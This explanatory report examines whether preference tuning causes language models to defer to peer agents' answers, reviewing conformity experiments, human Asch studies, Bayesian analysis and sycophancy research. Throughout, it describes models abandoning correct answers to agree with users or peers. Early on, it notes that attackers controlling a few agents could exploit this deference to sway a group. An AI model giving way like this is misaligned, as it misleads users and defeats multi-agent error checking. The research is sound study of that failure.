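# Does preference tuning make language models defer to peer agents?

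## What deference to peer agents is and how it is measured

Deference to peer agents is the tendency of a language model to change its answer to match the answers of other models. Suppose a model is asked which of Earth, Jupiter, Saturn and Neptune has the shortest day, and it correctly answers Jupiter. It is then shown that three other models all chose Saturn. When asked again, it answers Saturn, even though the only new information in the prompt was the other models' answers, with no argument for them.

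A *peer agent* is another model, real or simulated, whose answer is shown to the model being tested. It is neither the user nor a supervisor with authority to give orders. *Deference* describes what the model does, regardless of the cause. Many researchers attribute it to *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with someone at the expense of accuracy because training rewarded agreement. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, call this the dominant published explanation and object that nobody had properly checked it against models without that training. A switch from Jupiter to Saturn would also be consistent with imitation of human group behaviour or ordinary updating on evidence.

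Deference matters most where developers set agents to check each other's work, because checking helps only to the extent that the checkers make different mistakes. If three models each answer correctly 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If the second and third models instead see the first one's answer and adopt it, the vote is always unanimous but right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as one model alone. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, add that errors can cascade from agent to agent, and that an attacker who controls a few agents could exploit this deference to sway the whole group.

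### What each stage of training rewards

To blame preference tuning for any of this, one has to know where it sits among the other stages of training.

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually followed. The result is called a *base model*. Pretraining rewards whatever helps the model predict what people write next, rather than truth or agreement as such, and this presumably includes learning people's habit of going along with a group.

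Modern base models are trained on more than raw web pages, though. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models whose base versions were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and then 100 billion tokens in "midtraining". The developers included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the models for later training. A base model may therefore already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text.

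Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same next-token objective but trains the model on pairs of prompts and responses. The model learns to give high probability to the response in each example, without comparing it with other responses. If the examples show an assistant that politely gives way whenever someone disagrees, SFT will teach that too, even though no one has expressed a preference for it.

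*Preference tuning* trains a language model using judgments, made by people or automated judges, of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons. The reward model gives each response a score r, and developers usually assume that a judge prefers response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a large gap in scores means a near-certain choice. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the model as it was before DPO. Both methods reinforce the kinds of responses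 that judges pick, including agreement if judges tend to pick responses that agree with them.

That condition matters because preference data differ between developers. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs by comparing completions from their own SFT model with outputs from other language models. Ettinger and colleagues included multi-turn conversations in the preference data for their Instruct model and took steps to favour concise responses. Training on such data rewards several qualities at once, and any or none of them might lead to deference.

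Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge's approval with a rule. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem, a program checks the answer, and the model earns a reward only if the answer is correct.

Developers usually train models in the order pretraining, SFT, preference tuning, RLVR, but some use a different one. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints, or saved copies, that several open model families provide. Apertus 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning before DPO, followed by a final alignment stage. Olmo 3's RL-Zero branch applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or preference tuning.

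The effect of preference tuning on deference is the difference between how much a model defers just before that stage and just after it, under the same pressure from peers. Measuring it requires both checkpoints. Lambert and colleagues released a checkpoint after each training stage, which makes model families like theirs especially useful here. Many other developers release only a base model and a finished assistant, often with "Instruct" in its name. This report calls the finished assistant the *tuned model*, and it combines the effects of every training stage after the base model.

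### The standard experiment

In the basic experiment, a researcher records a model's answer to a question, then asks again with peers' answers in the prompt and records the new answer. The peers' answers are usually scripted. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) uses six peers, each with a first name and a templated line such as "I go with (B)". All six give the same wrong answer in one condition and the correct answer in another. In the baseline, three peers give the correct answer and the other three each choose a different wrong one. Comparing the unanimous conditions with this baseline lets the researchers measure what unanimity adds to the mere presence of other speakers.

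Scripting the peers' answers lets the researcher change one thing at a time. Real models differ in how they phrase an answer and how sure they sound, and they do not give wrong answers on demand. But scripted peers are somewhat artificial. Six competent models would rarely all miss an easy question in the same way, and a model that has learned this might reasonably trust a unanimous group more than the scripted answers warrant.

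Similar experiments can differ in whether the model sees its own first answer. Qu and colleagues leave it in the conversation, so a model that switches is retracting what it said. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, instead write a new dialogue in which the peers speak first and the model speaks last. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, likewise compare a run in which the model answers alone with a separate run in which six peers have already answered. In both of these studies, the model answers the same question in two unconnected prompts, so it isn't retracting anything when its answers differ, and only the researcher can see the difference.

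Weng and colleagues also use a longer version to test whether a good record makes the group more persuasive. The peers answer correctly for several rounds, then all give the same wrong answer on the question that counts.

A raw count of changed answers will overstate deference unless it is compared with a control, because a model may change its answer just because the prompt got longer or because it was half guessing. Zhu and colleagues therefore include a condition in which the peers' answers are random, so that there is no majority to follow. Qu and colleagues include one in which all six peers say only that they are unsure, and even there about a quarter of the answers changed.

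Guessing is also why Zhu and colleagues keep only the factual questions that the model first answered correctly. A wrong first answer could be a firm false belief or a guess, and the two may not respond to pressure in the same way. Kumarappan and Mujoo use a stricter filter, requiring the model to have given the correct option a probability above 0.8 when no peers were present.

### Three measures from one set of results

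In an invented example, a researcher asks a model 100 questions and then shows it answers from three peers that always agree with one another and disagree with the model.

| First answer | Peers' shared answer | Questions | Keeps first answer | Takes peers' answer | Moves to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 36 | 21 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |

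The *conformity rate* is the share of questions on which the model switches from its own answer to the peers' answer. Here that is 21 + 12 out of 100, or 33 per cent.

*Harmful revision* is the share of initially correct answers that end up wrong. Qu and colleagues write it as P(a_f ≠ t | a_0 = t), where a_0 is the first answer, a_f the final one and t the correct one. In the table, 21 + 3 of the 60 initially correct answers end up wrong, or 40 per cent.

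*Beneficial revision* is the share of initially wrong answers that end up right, P(a_f = t | a_0 ≠ t). Here it is 12 out of 40, or 30 per cent.

The model was right on 60 questions alone and is right on 48 after meeting its peers (36 + 12).

In three of the harmful revisions, the model moved to a wrong answer that no peer had given, so these are not deference. Researchers differ on whether to count them. Weng and colleagues' conformity rate under wrong peers counts every initially right answer that turns wrong, so it equals the harmful revision rate, which is 40 per cent here. Zhu and colleagues' "conformity level" on factual questions counts only moves from a right answer to the peers' own answer, which gives 21 out of 60, or 35 per cent. The same hundred questions can therefore yield 33, 35 or 40 per cent under nearly the same name, so comparing figures across papers requires checking the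 definitions first.

The two rates, 40 and 30, come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that this model is easier to mislead than to correct, though it may be. As Qu and colleagues point out about their own results, the questions a model misses alone are probably harder, and a peer's answer letter alone may not be enough to help with a hard question.

### Three claims that need different comparisons

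Discussions of deference and preference tuning often conflate three claims: that tuned models defer, that preference tuning makes them defer more, and that preference tuning is the source of deference.

To show that tuned models defer, a researcher only needs to test a tuned model with and without peers and include a decent control. Qu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on four models, all Instruct versions. Researchers cannot determine from such an experiment which stage of training produced the effect, however large it is.

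To show that preference tuning increases deference, a researcher needs to compare the checkpoints from immediately before and after that stage. Comparing the base model with the finished assistant measures the combined effect of every training stage. In a hypothetical model family, the conformity rate is 30 per cent in the base model, 15 per cent after SFT, 25 per cent after DPO and still 25 per cent in the final model, after RLVR. Preference tuning, here DPO, raised the rate by 10 percentage points, although training as a whole lowered it by 5.

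Showing that preference tuning creates deference requires all of that, plus evidence that the checkpoint before preference tuning did not already defer more than the control condition shows. In the imaginary family, that checkpoint already defers at a rate of 15 per cent (assuming a control rate near zero), so preference tuning increased deference but did not create it. A base model that defers counts against the claim that preference tuning created the behaviour, but not against the claim that preference tuning made it worse.

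Harmful revision can be misleading in comparisons between checkpoints because it counts only questions that the model first got right, and a better model gets more questions right, including harder ones. Suppose a base model alone answers 40 easy questions correctly, and the tuned model answers those 40 and 20 hard ones. If both models give way on 20 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones, the base model's harmful revision is 8 out of 40, or 20 per cent, while the tuned model's is 8 + 12 out of 60, or 33 per cent. The tuned model looks much more pliable, even though both models give way at the same rate on questions of equal difficulty. This is a realistic concern because Zhu and colleagues found more conformity on harder questions. Comparing the models only on questions that both answer correctly alone avoids the problem, and Kumarappan and Mujoo use matched pools of questions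 in their comparison.

Attributing deference to sycophancy requires further evidence. A clear rise in deference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints would show that something in preference tuning raised it, but not that the cause was a reward for agreeing. Establishing that cause requires evidence about the preference data, or an experiment that changes only the data.

### Where the design came from

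The social psychologist Solomon Asch designed the experiment for people in the mid-twentieth century. Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and took turns saying aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer first. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports that people who judged the lines alone were right over 99 per cent of the time.

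In Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), 123 subjects did much worse under group pressure, accepting the majority's wrong answers in 36.8 per cent of their judgements, though about a quarter of them never gave way. Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, but fifteen opponents had no more effect than three. A truthful partner cut errors to about a quarter of their former level, and a partner who was further from the truth than the majority still reduced the error rate to 9 per cent of judgements. Macmillan's *14.2 Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*, a section of a psychology textbook, reports that later repetitions found a considerable effect everywhere, with some decline in North America and some variation between cultures.

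Studies of language models keep much of Asch's design, including the unanimous wrong majority, the subject who answers late, varying numbers of opponents, and the lone dissenter. Asch had to measure solitary accuracy on other people, because his subjects could not forget the group and judge again. A model can answer the same question alone in a fresh prompt, so it serves as its own control. The drawback is that a model answering from memory may have good reason to doubt itself, whereas anyone could see which line was longer in Asch's task.

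Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, and those who had yielded gave different reasons for the same behavior. Some had decided that they were wrong and the others right, some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results, and some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves and tried to hide it. Asch warned in his 1956 monograph that the notion of conformity is "a restatement, in the guise of an explanation", of the events it is meant to explain. His warning also applies to language models, because a high conformity rate does not explain why a model yielded.

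Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) divides the reasons people conform into two kinds. *Normative* influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations and so keep their approval. *Informational* influence is taking what others say as evidence about reality. To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard ran Asch's task on 101 students at New York University and varied how much approval was at stake. Students who sat face to face with three of the experimenters' accomplices made an average of 7.08 errors in the accomplices' direction over two series of 18 judgements. Students who sat behind partitions and gave supposedly anonymous answers by pressing buttons still averaged 5.92. Asch's subjects who judged alone had averaged well under one error.

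Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people treat the judgements of others as information even when they have little approval to gain. The conclusion is reasonable, but many students did not realise that the partitions made them anonymous, so some of the remaining errors may still have come from a wish to fit in. The experimenters also increased the group pressure by promising theatre tickets to the members of the five groups with the fewest errors. Errors in the anonymous setting then rose to 12.47, even though the prize rewarded accuracy, and seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned feeling obliged to the others.

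In another of their variations, students in the anonymous setting wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's, and errors dropped from 5.92 to 1.37. Some modern experiments come close to this variation by keeping a model's first answer in the conversation, while others start a fresh prompt. Models may not react as the students did, but it would be unwise to treat the two designs as interchangeable.

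Deutsch and Gerard also imagined a person who judges which of two lines is longer, then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gives the opposite answer. The person might well change their mind, but hardly to please the instrument. A model that follows its peers on a factual question could be in much the same position. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, argue that questions with correct answers mostly capture informational influence, because the peers' opinions provide information about the answer. They instead use a vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The model has a stated preference, its peers favour the other fruit, and the prompt says either that everyone will see the model's vote or that nobody will. The peers say the same thing in both cases, so if the model follows them more often when its vote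 is public, the difference cannot come from anything it learned about the fruit.

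## Three explanations and what each predicts

Preference tuning, imitation of people and updating on evidence could each lead a model to drop its own answer in favour of its peers'. The model could also simply be copying, continuing a pattern of repeated letters in its prompt as it would even if no group were involved. All four explanations could apply to one model at once. Their predictions differ only in some situations, so only experiments in those situations can tell them apart.

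### The argument from preference tuning

The argument needs three premises:

1. People who compare responses tend to prefer the one that agrees with the user.
2. Training on those comparisons makes a model agree with users more.
3. A model that has learned to agree with users will also agree with other models.

Papers that attribute deference to preference tuning usually cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression to predict the raters' choices from those labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but the effect was small. No single feature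 changed the probability that a rater would choose a response by more than about 6 per cent. Raters also favoured more truthful responses.

A further test used 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant, scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This comparison favoured the endorsements, because each was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections offered no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsements still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

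In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three preference datasets and also asked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They measured the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable response minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one. This gap was 10.6 points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Raters often favoured agreement most where it was appropriate. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred pushback. Raters therefore reward unwarranted agreement in some preference data, and anyone who uses this to explain a particular model's behaviour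 ought to say which data its developer used.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training against a reward makes a model agree more with a user's false claim. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x before preference tuning, and r(x, y) the reward for that response. RLHF usually rewards high scores while penalising drift from the starting model, and β sets how strongly the reward counts against that penalty. The ideal result is

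π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response becomes more or less common according to the exponential of its reward.

Suppose that a share p of the starting model's responses agree with the false claim and the rest correct it. Training then changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing responses and m₀ its average over the correcting ones. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. For small β, this comes down to which group has the higher average reward.

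As an invented example, if every agreeing response scores one point more than every correcting response and β = 1, a model that agreed 30 per cent of the time before tuning will agree 54 per cent of the time afterwards (0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7)). A model that agreed 1 per cent of the time will agree only 2.7 per cent of the time. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification nearly vanishes where the starting model is confident regardless of what the user thinks, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

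They conclude that such a bias comes from the reward, and that optimization can amplify it but does not create it. In the formula, a response with zero probability stays at zero. But with a reward gap of five points instead of one, the model that agreed 1 per cent of the time ends up agreeing 60 per cent of the time. Anyone comparing the checkpoints from before and after training would reasonably say that training had produced the behaviour.

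Shapira and colleagues also relate the reward to raters' preferences, which they measure for each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response as the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one. If the reward model fits these preferences perfectly, agreeing responses have the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds is positive. This average can be negative even when raters favour agreement in most pairs. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing response 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average is about −0.09, and weak optimization will reduce agreement.

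These results assume the ideal case of a reward model with unlimited data and training that reaches the exact optimum, and the comparison of average rewards holds only for weak optimization. To see how often the condition holds in practice, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and the correcting responses scored higher for most of the others. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the others. The overall effect of preference tuning therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

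Sharma and colleagues also found mixed effects. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses made the language model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, but reinforcement learning increased some other kinds of sycophancy, such as biased feedback on a user's work. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, and they attributed it partly to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

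Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing only the reward. They trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that followed a written rubric. For each of 20 values, one rubric emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. The rubric for social harmony, for instance, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, against 36.9 per cent for models trained to emphasise the opposites, and all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. This is good evidence that a reward can cause agreement, but three points is a small difference for values chosen because they seemed likely to produce the effect. Twenty values picked at random gave differences in both directions.

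### From users to peers

None of this evidence involves another model. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with users, and Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. Raters have an obvious motive to favour a response that agrees with the user, especially if they wrote the prompt or imagine that they did, but they have no such motive to favour one that agrees with a third party.

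An assistant trained to please users might even resist deferring to its peers. Someone who asks a model to check three other models' work presumably wants an honest check, and agreeing with a mistake all three made would not please them for long.

The habit could still carry over in at least two ways. Even if raters rewarded only agreement with the user, training might teach a broader lesson, such as going along with whatever the prompt asserts. Or the model might fail to distinguish peers from the user, since experimenters often put the peers' answers inside the user's message. Either way, preference tuning should make a model more responsive to both users and peers. Testing this requires applying user pressure and peer pressure to checkpoints from before and after preference tuning.

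Papers often give little space to the step from deferring to users to deferring to peers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes sycophancy as a tendency to match "a user's or counterpart's" beliefs, and offers RLHF as a candidate explanation for why negotiating agents concede too early. The research it cites is about assistants and their users, so it doesn't directly support the words "or counterpart's". Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, are more careful. They suggest as a "plausible mechanism" that preference tuning rewards deference to information in the prompt and that this deference generalizes to groups. They also distinguish conformity to a group from sycophancy towards a user.

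One result from Kumarappan and Mujoo does not quite fit the carry-over premise. A user who forcefully asserted a wrong answer made a tuned Llama model abandon 44 per cent of its correct answers, while a jury of three named models arguing for the same wrong answer made it abandon 75.75 per cent. Padding the user's message to the length of the jury's made almost no difference. If the model had learned to defer to users and then extended the habit to peers, one might expect the user to have the stronger effect. The comparison is uneven, though, because the jury had three voices and gave arguments, while the user was alone and only insisted.

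### Imitating people

People often repeat what others have just written, and a base model learns to predict this. If a fifth person agrees in 90 per cent of forum threads where four people have already given the same answer, a model that predicts these threads well will give agreement a probability of about 90 per cent. Some people may agree because the answer is right and others because they don't feel like arguing, but the model can predict agreement from the overall frequency alone.

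When an experimenter casts the model as the last speaker in a group, it may go along with a wrong answer, even on a question it answers correctly alone, because a person in that position might well do the same. This would not require rewarding the model for agreeing, so the base model should already show the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning might then weaken it by training the model to answer as an assistant instead of as another participant.

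A model that imitates people well should reproduce the patterns found in research on human conformity. Asch found effects of group size and unanimity. Bajaj and Tiganj also list the greater weight that people give to experts, and informational cascades, in which people follow earlier choices instead of their own information.

A sensible reasoner would also show these patterns, at least in part, because experts are more often right and the tenth member of a group adds little evidence if the later members copied the earlier ones. Better tests of imitation vary something that matters to people but carries no information about the answer, such as whether votes are public or private in Bito and colleagues' fruit experiment. Zhu and colleagues found another possible case. Models conformed more when the peers said things like "Kings, in my opinion" than when each gave only the bare answer. The extra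 words add almost no evidence and break up the exact repetition that copying would depend on, but they make the exchange sound more like people talking, so the result modestly supports imitation.

### Copying a repeated answer

After six lines of "I choose B", B is a likely next token whether or not the lines came from six different speakers. Pretraining text is full of lists, tables and refrains, and a model gets better at predicting them by continuing the pattern. The copying explanation therefore predicts deference in base models, as social imitation does, but it predicts the same effect even when the repeated text doesn't come from a group or make a claim.

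Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, included a control for the effect of merely mentioning an option. Before a multiple-choice question, they inserted a sentence such as "One of the listed options is B", which is true of any question with an option B and doesn't endorse it. This moved every model they tested towards B. The shift ranged from half the size to the full size of the one they got by saying that a professor who specializes in the topic had chosen B. Some of this may be reasonable inference, since a reader might take the mention of B as a hint. Even so, any study of peer influence that lacks such a control probably attributes some of this effect to social influence.

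Zhu and colleagues' condition with random peer answers does not rule out copying either. It shows that a longer prompt with more speakers does little harm by itself, but it also removes the repeated letter that the model could copy. In a better test of copying, they replaced the individual answers with one line from an organiser stating that all the previous participants had chosen B. This gave the model the same information about the group with far less repetition, and conformity fell substantially. They tried this because the model's attention had fallen heavily on the repeated answers in an example they inspected. The result fits copying well, but a one-line summary is also less like a conversation, so imitation could explain some of the drop.

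In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, a summary line had the opposite effect. Three unlabelled arguments for a wrong answer overturned 35.75 per cent of correct answers. Adding a closing line that all three perspectives agreed on that answer raised the figure to 81 per cent. They attribute the increase to the asserted consensus. Copying could also have contributed, because the line contains "the answer is" followed by a letter, and their main version of the prompt ended with "The correct answer is (". But they tried eleven versions of the line, including "3 of 3 sources" and "100 of 100 sources", and concluded that the plausibility of the claim mattered more than the size of the number, which copying alone would not explain.

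### Peers' answers as evidence

The remaining explanation is that the model changes its answer because the peers have given it information. Bayes' rule says how far it should move:

P(B | answers) = P(B) · P(answers | B) / Σₖ P(k) · P(answers | k),

where k runs over all the options. The rule weighs how probable B was beforehand against how much better B explains the peers' answers than the other options do.

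Suppose a question has four options, and the model is 80 per cent sure of A, with the rest spread evenly over B, C and D. Three peers say B. Each peer is right 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, so it picks each wrong option 10 per cent of the time. A peer is therefore seven times as likely to say B if B is correct as if A is correct.

The model starts with relative weights of 12, 1, 1 and 1 on the four options, or 80 per cent on A and 6.7 per cent on each of the others. Each independent vote for B multiplies B's weight by seven, so three of them multiply it by 343. If the three peers are copies of one source, their votes count as one and multiply B's weight by only seven.

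| Peers who all say B | Weights on A, B, C, D | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 12, 1, 1, 1 | 80% | 7% |
| Three independent peers, each right 70% of the time | 12, 343, 1, 1 | 3% | 96% |
| Three copies of one source, right 70% of the time | 12, 7, 1, 1 | 57% | 33% |
| Three independent peers, each right 40% of the time | 12, 8, 1, 1 | 55% | 36% |

The model ought to switch if its peers are independent and keep A if they are copies. An observer sees the same prompt and the same three answers in both cases, so switching to a unanimous majority's answer does not by itself show sycophancy, even if the majority was wrong.

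Real peers fall somewhere between these extremes, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. If the model assigns about a 40 per cent probability to all three peers being copies of one source, and otherwise treats them as independent, A and B are equally likely. Small differences in a model's assumptions about its peers can therefore determine whether switching is reasonable.

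Even a model that is 99 per cent sure of A should lean slightly towards B, at 53 per cent, after three independent peers of this quality choose B. The confidence filter that Kumarappan and Mujoo use therefore excludes guesses but not reasonable updating. The calculation also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. Yao and colleagues found that tuned models typically put 89 per cent or more on their chosen answer, well above their actual accuracy. An overconfident model should give its peers more weight than its own probabilities suggest.

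*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tries to identify choices that evidence cannot explain. It looks at trials in which the private and public information together make each option exactly 50 per cent likely, so a Bayesian has no reason to prefer either. The models sided more often with their private information in a medical and an investment task, but with the public information in a legal one. The paper tentatively interprets the legal result as a sign of normative influence, but the models could also have overestimated how reliable the public information was.

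*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) has a model fill in a blank many times alone, then checks whether the model had already used the group's word. If so, the group may have resolved the model's uncertainty. If the model adopts a word it never produced alone, the paper treats this as closer to normative influence. The distinction is sensible, but a model could also adopt a new word for other reasons. An answer with a probability of 0.1 per cent could easily fail to appear in a few hundred trials, yet three independent peers like those in the example above would raise its probability to about 26 per cent. Copying could also produce a new word.

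### Where the predictions part

Zhu and colleagues report deference in base models, as do Kumarappan and Mujoo. Imitation, copying and evidence all allow for this, so the finding does not help to choose between them. A base model trained on assistant-style text could have learned to imitate sycophantic assistants without any preference tuning of its own.

Comparing an SFT checkpoint with its preference-tuned successor is more useful, because only the preference-tuning explanation specifically predicts that switching rises between the two. Even then, the switching rate can mislead. Yao and colleagues separate the *gap*, which is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one in log-probability before any pressure, from the *push*, which is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If preference tuning increases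 the push from 3 to 5 but also increases the gap from 2.5 to 6, the model stops switching even though the suggestion influences it more.

Comparing how readily a model follows correct and incorrect peers can help identify evidence updating only when the model can check the peers' arguments or has their past record. When the peers give only a letter, nothing in the prompt indicates which of them are correct. The model may still switch more readily to a correct answer because it already favoured that answer somewhat, and any pressure to switch would have the same effect, whatever its source.

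Confidence also does little to separate the explanations. Zhu and colleagues found that models were surer of their answers on questions where they never conformed, as Bayes' rule predicts. But people also conform less when they are sure, a tendency to copy has to overcome a stronger preference for the model's own answer, and Shapira and colleagues' formula gives little amplification when the starting model is confident. Finding that a model gives way equally often on firmly and loosely held answers would be more informative. Yao and colleagues argue that such a model is showing "compliance" rather than updating on evidence. That seems right when one user merely says "I think the answer is B". It would be less convincing with three independent peers, since in the example above a Bayesian switches whether it starts out 80 or 99 per cent sure.

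| Comparison | Preference tuning | Social imitation | Copying | Evidence updating | Where predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base against tuned model | Tuned model defers more | Base model already defers | Base model already defers, even without speakers | Base model may already defer | Deference in the base model fits the last three, and also fits preference tuning as an amplifier |
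| SFT against preference-tuned checkpoint | Push rises if the data reward agreement | No particular change | No particular change | Changes only if the model judges itself or its peers differently | The last three predict no rise from rewarded agreement |
| Right against wrong peers | Follows both | Follows both | Follows both | Follows right peers more if it can check their arguments or record | All four, if peers give only a letter |
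| User against peers | User has more influence, unless the habit carries over fully | Whoever people would follow, such as a group or an expert | No difference if wording and position match | The more reliable source has more influence | Imitation and evidence both favour experts |
| High against low confidence | Fewer switches when sure, but may give way even to weak pressure | Fewer switches when sure | Fewer switches when sure | Fewer switches when sure, by the amount Bayes' rule gives | All four |

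## Base and tuned models facing a unanimous majority

Zhu and colleagues compared base and tuned models in four families of small open models, and in all four the tuned models resisted a wrong majority better than the base models did. If preference tuning were the main source of deference, we would expect the reverse. But their prompt is essentially a list of identical answers with room for one more, so a base model might conform just by continuing the list.

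### How the experiment works

Each prompt reads like the transcript of a psychology experiment. It opens with the number of participants and an instruction to answer "based on your knowledge". An organiser asks a question, the other participants all give the same wrong answer, and the transcript ends with a statement that it is the model's turn. The model faces between one and nine peers. Zhu and colleagues drew a new wrong answer for each group size. If the correct answer is A, three peers might all say C, while seven might all say D.

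The researchers compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. For each model, they counted only the questions it had first answered correctly without peers. They always took the model's most probable output, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

The tuned Llama also answered other kinds of questions, including object counting, common sense and political opinions. It conformed more as the group grew, whether or not the questions had correct answers. On the counting task and on PopQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, it gave many answers that were neither correct nor the same as the peers'.

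### Less conformity after tuning

In every family, the tuned version conformed less than the base version. The drop was large in Gemma and Llama, and small in Mistral and Qwen, whose base versions conformed little. Zhu and colleagues plot these rates but don't give the numbers, so the exact size of each drop is unclear.

The result counts against the claim that preference tuning created the deference, at least in Gemma and Llama. It doesn't show that preference tuning reduces deference, because the Instruct versions also went through other stages of training.

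Each model also had its own pool of questions, which could bias the comparison in either direction. The tuned model's pool probably contains more hard questions, whose answers are easy to overturn, but the base model's probably contains more lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn too. The different pools probably don't explain the whole result, though, because Kumarappan and Mujoo used matched questions and found that base models yielded at least as often as tuned ones in 10 of 12 comparisons.

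Zhu and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B with a user in place of the peers. They took trivia questions that the model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. One question asked for the Latin term meaning "word for word", and the user added, "I trust that the answer must be Literalis." The base model gave a sycophantic answer 63.20 per cent of the time, compared with 25.18 per cent for the tuned model. This counts against the preference-tuning explanation, which applies most directly to agreement with users.

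The gap may be somewhat inflated. Each model's sycophantic and correct answers add up to exactly 100 per cent, which suggests that the researchers counted every wrong answer as sycophantic. If so, a base model that lost track of the conversation would count as having agreed with the user. When the user instead offered two wrong answers ("Literalis or Fidelis"), the rates fell to 41.37 and 12.37 per cent.

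### Hard questions and lucky guesses

The tuned Llama conformed much more in subjects it knew less about, with a correlation of −0.777 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 MMLU subjects. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found a stronger correlation of −0.92 after averaging each subject's accuracy and conformity over 23 tuned models facing four wrong peers.

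Lucky guesses could produce much of this correlation. Suppose a model knows some of the answers in a subject and guesses the rest at random from four options. Three guesses in four are wrong, so there is one lucky guess for every three wrong answers. If the model's accuracy is a, the share of its correct answers that are guesses is

(1 − a) / 3a.

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, lucky guesses make up about 8 per cent of its correct answers when it is right 80 per cent of the time, and 50 per cent when it is right 40 per cent of the time. A model that gave up all its guesses and kept every answer it knew could therefore have a conformity rate of about 8 per cent in one subject and 50 per cent in another.

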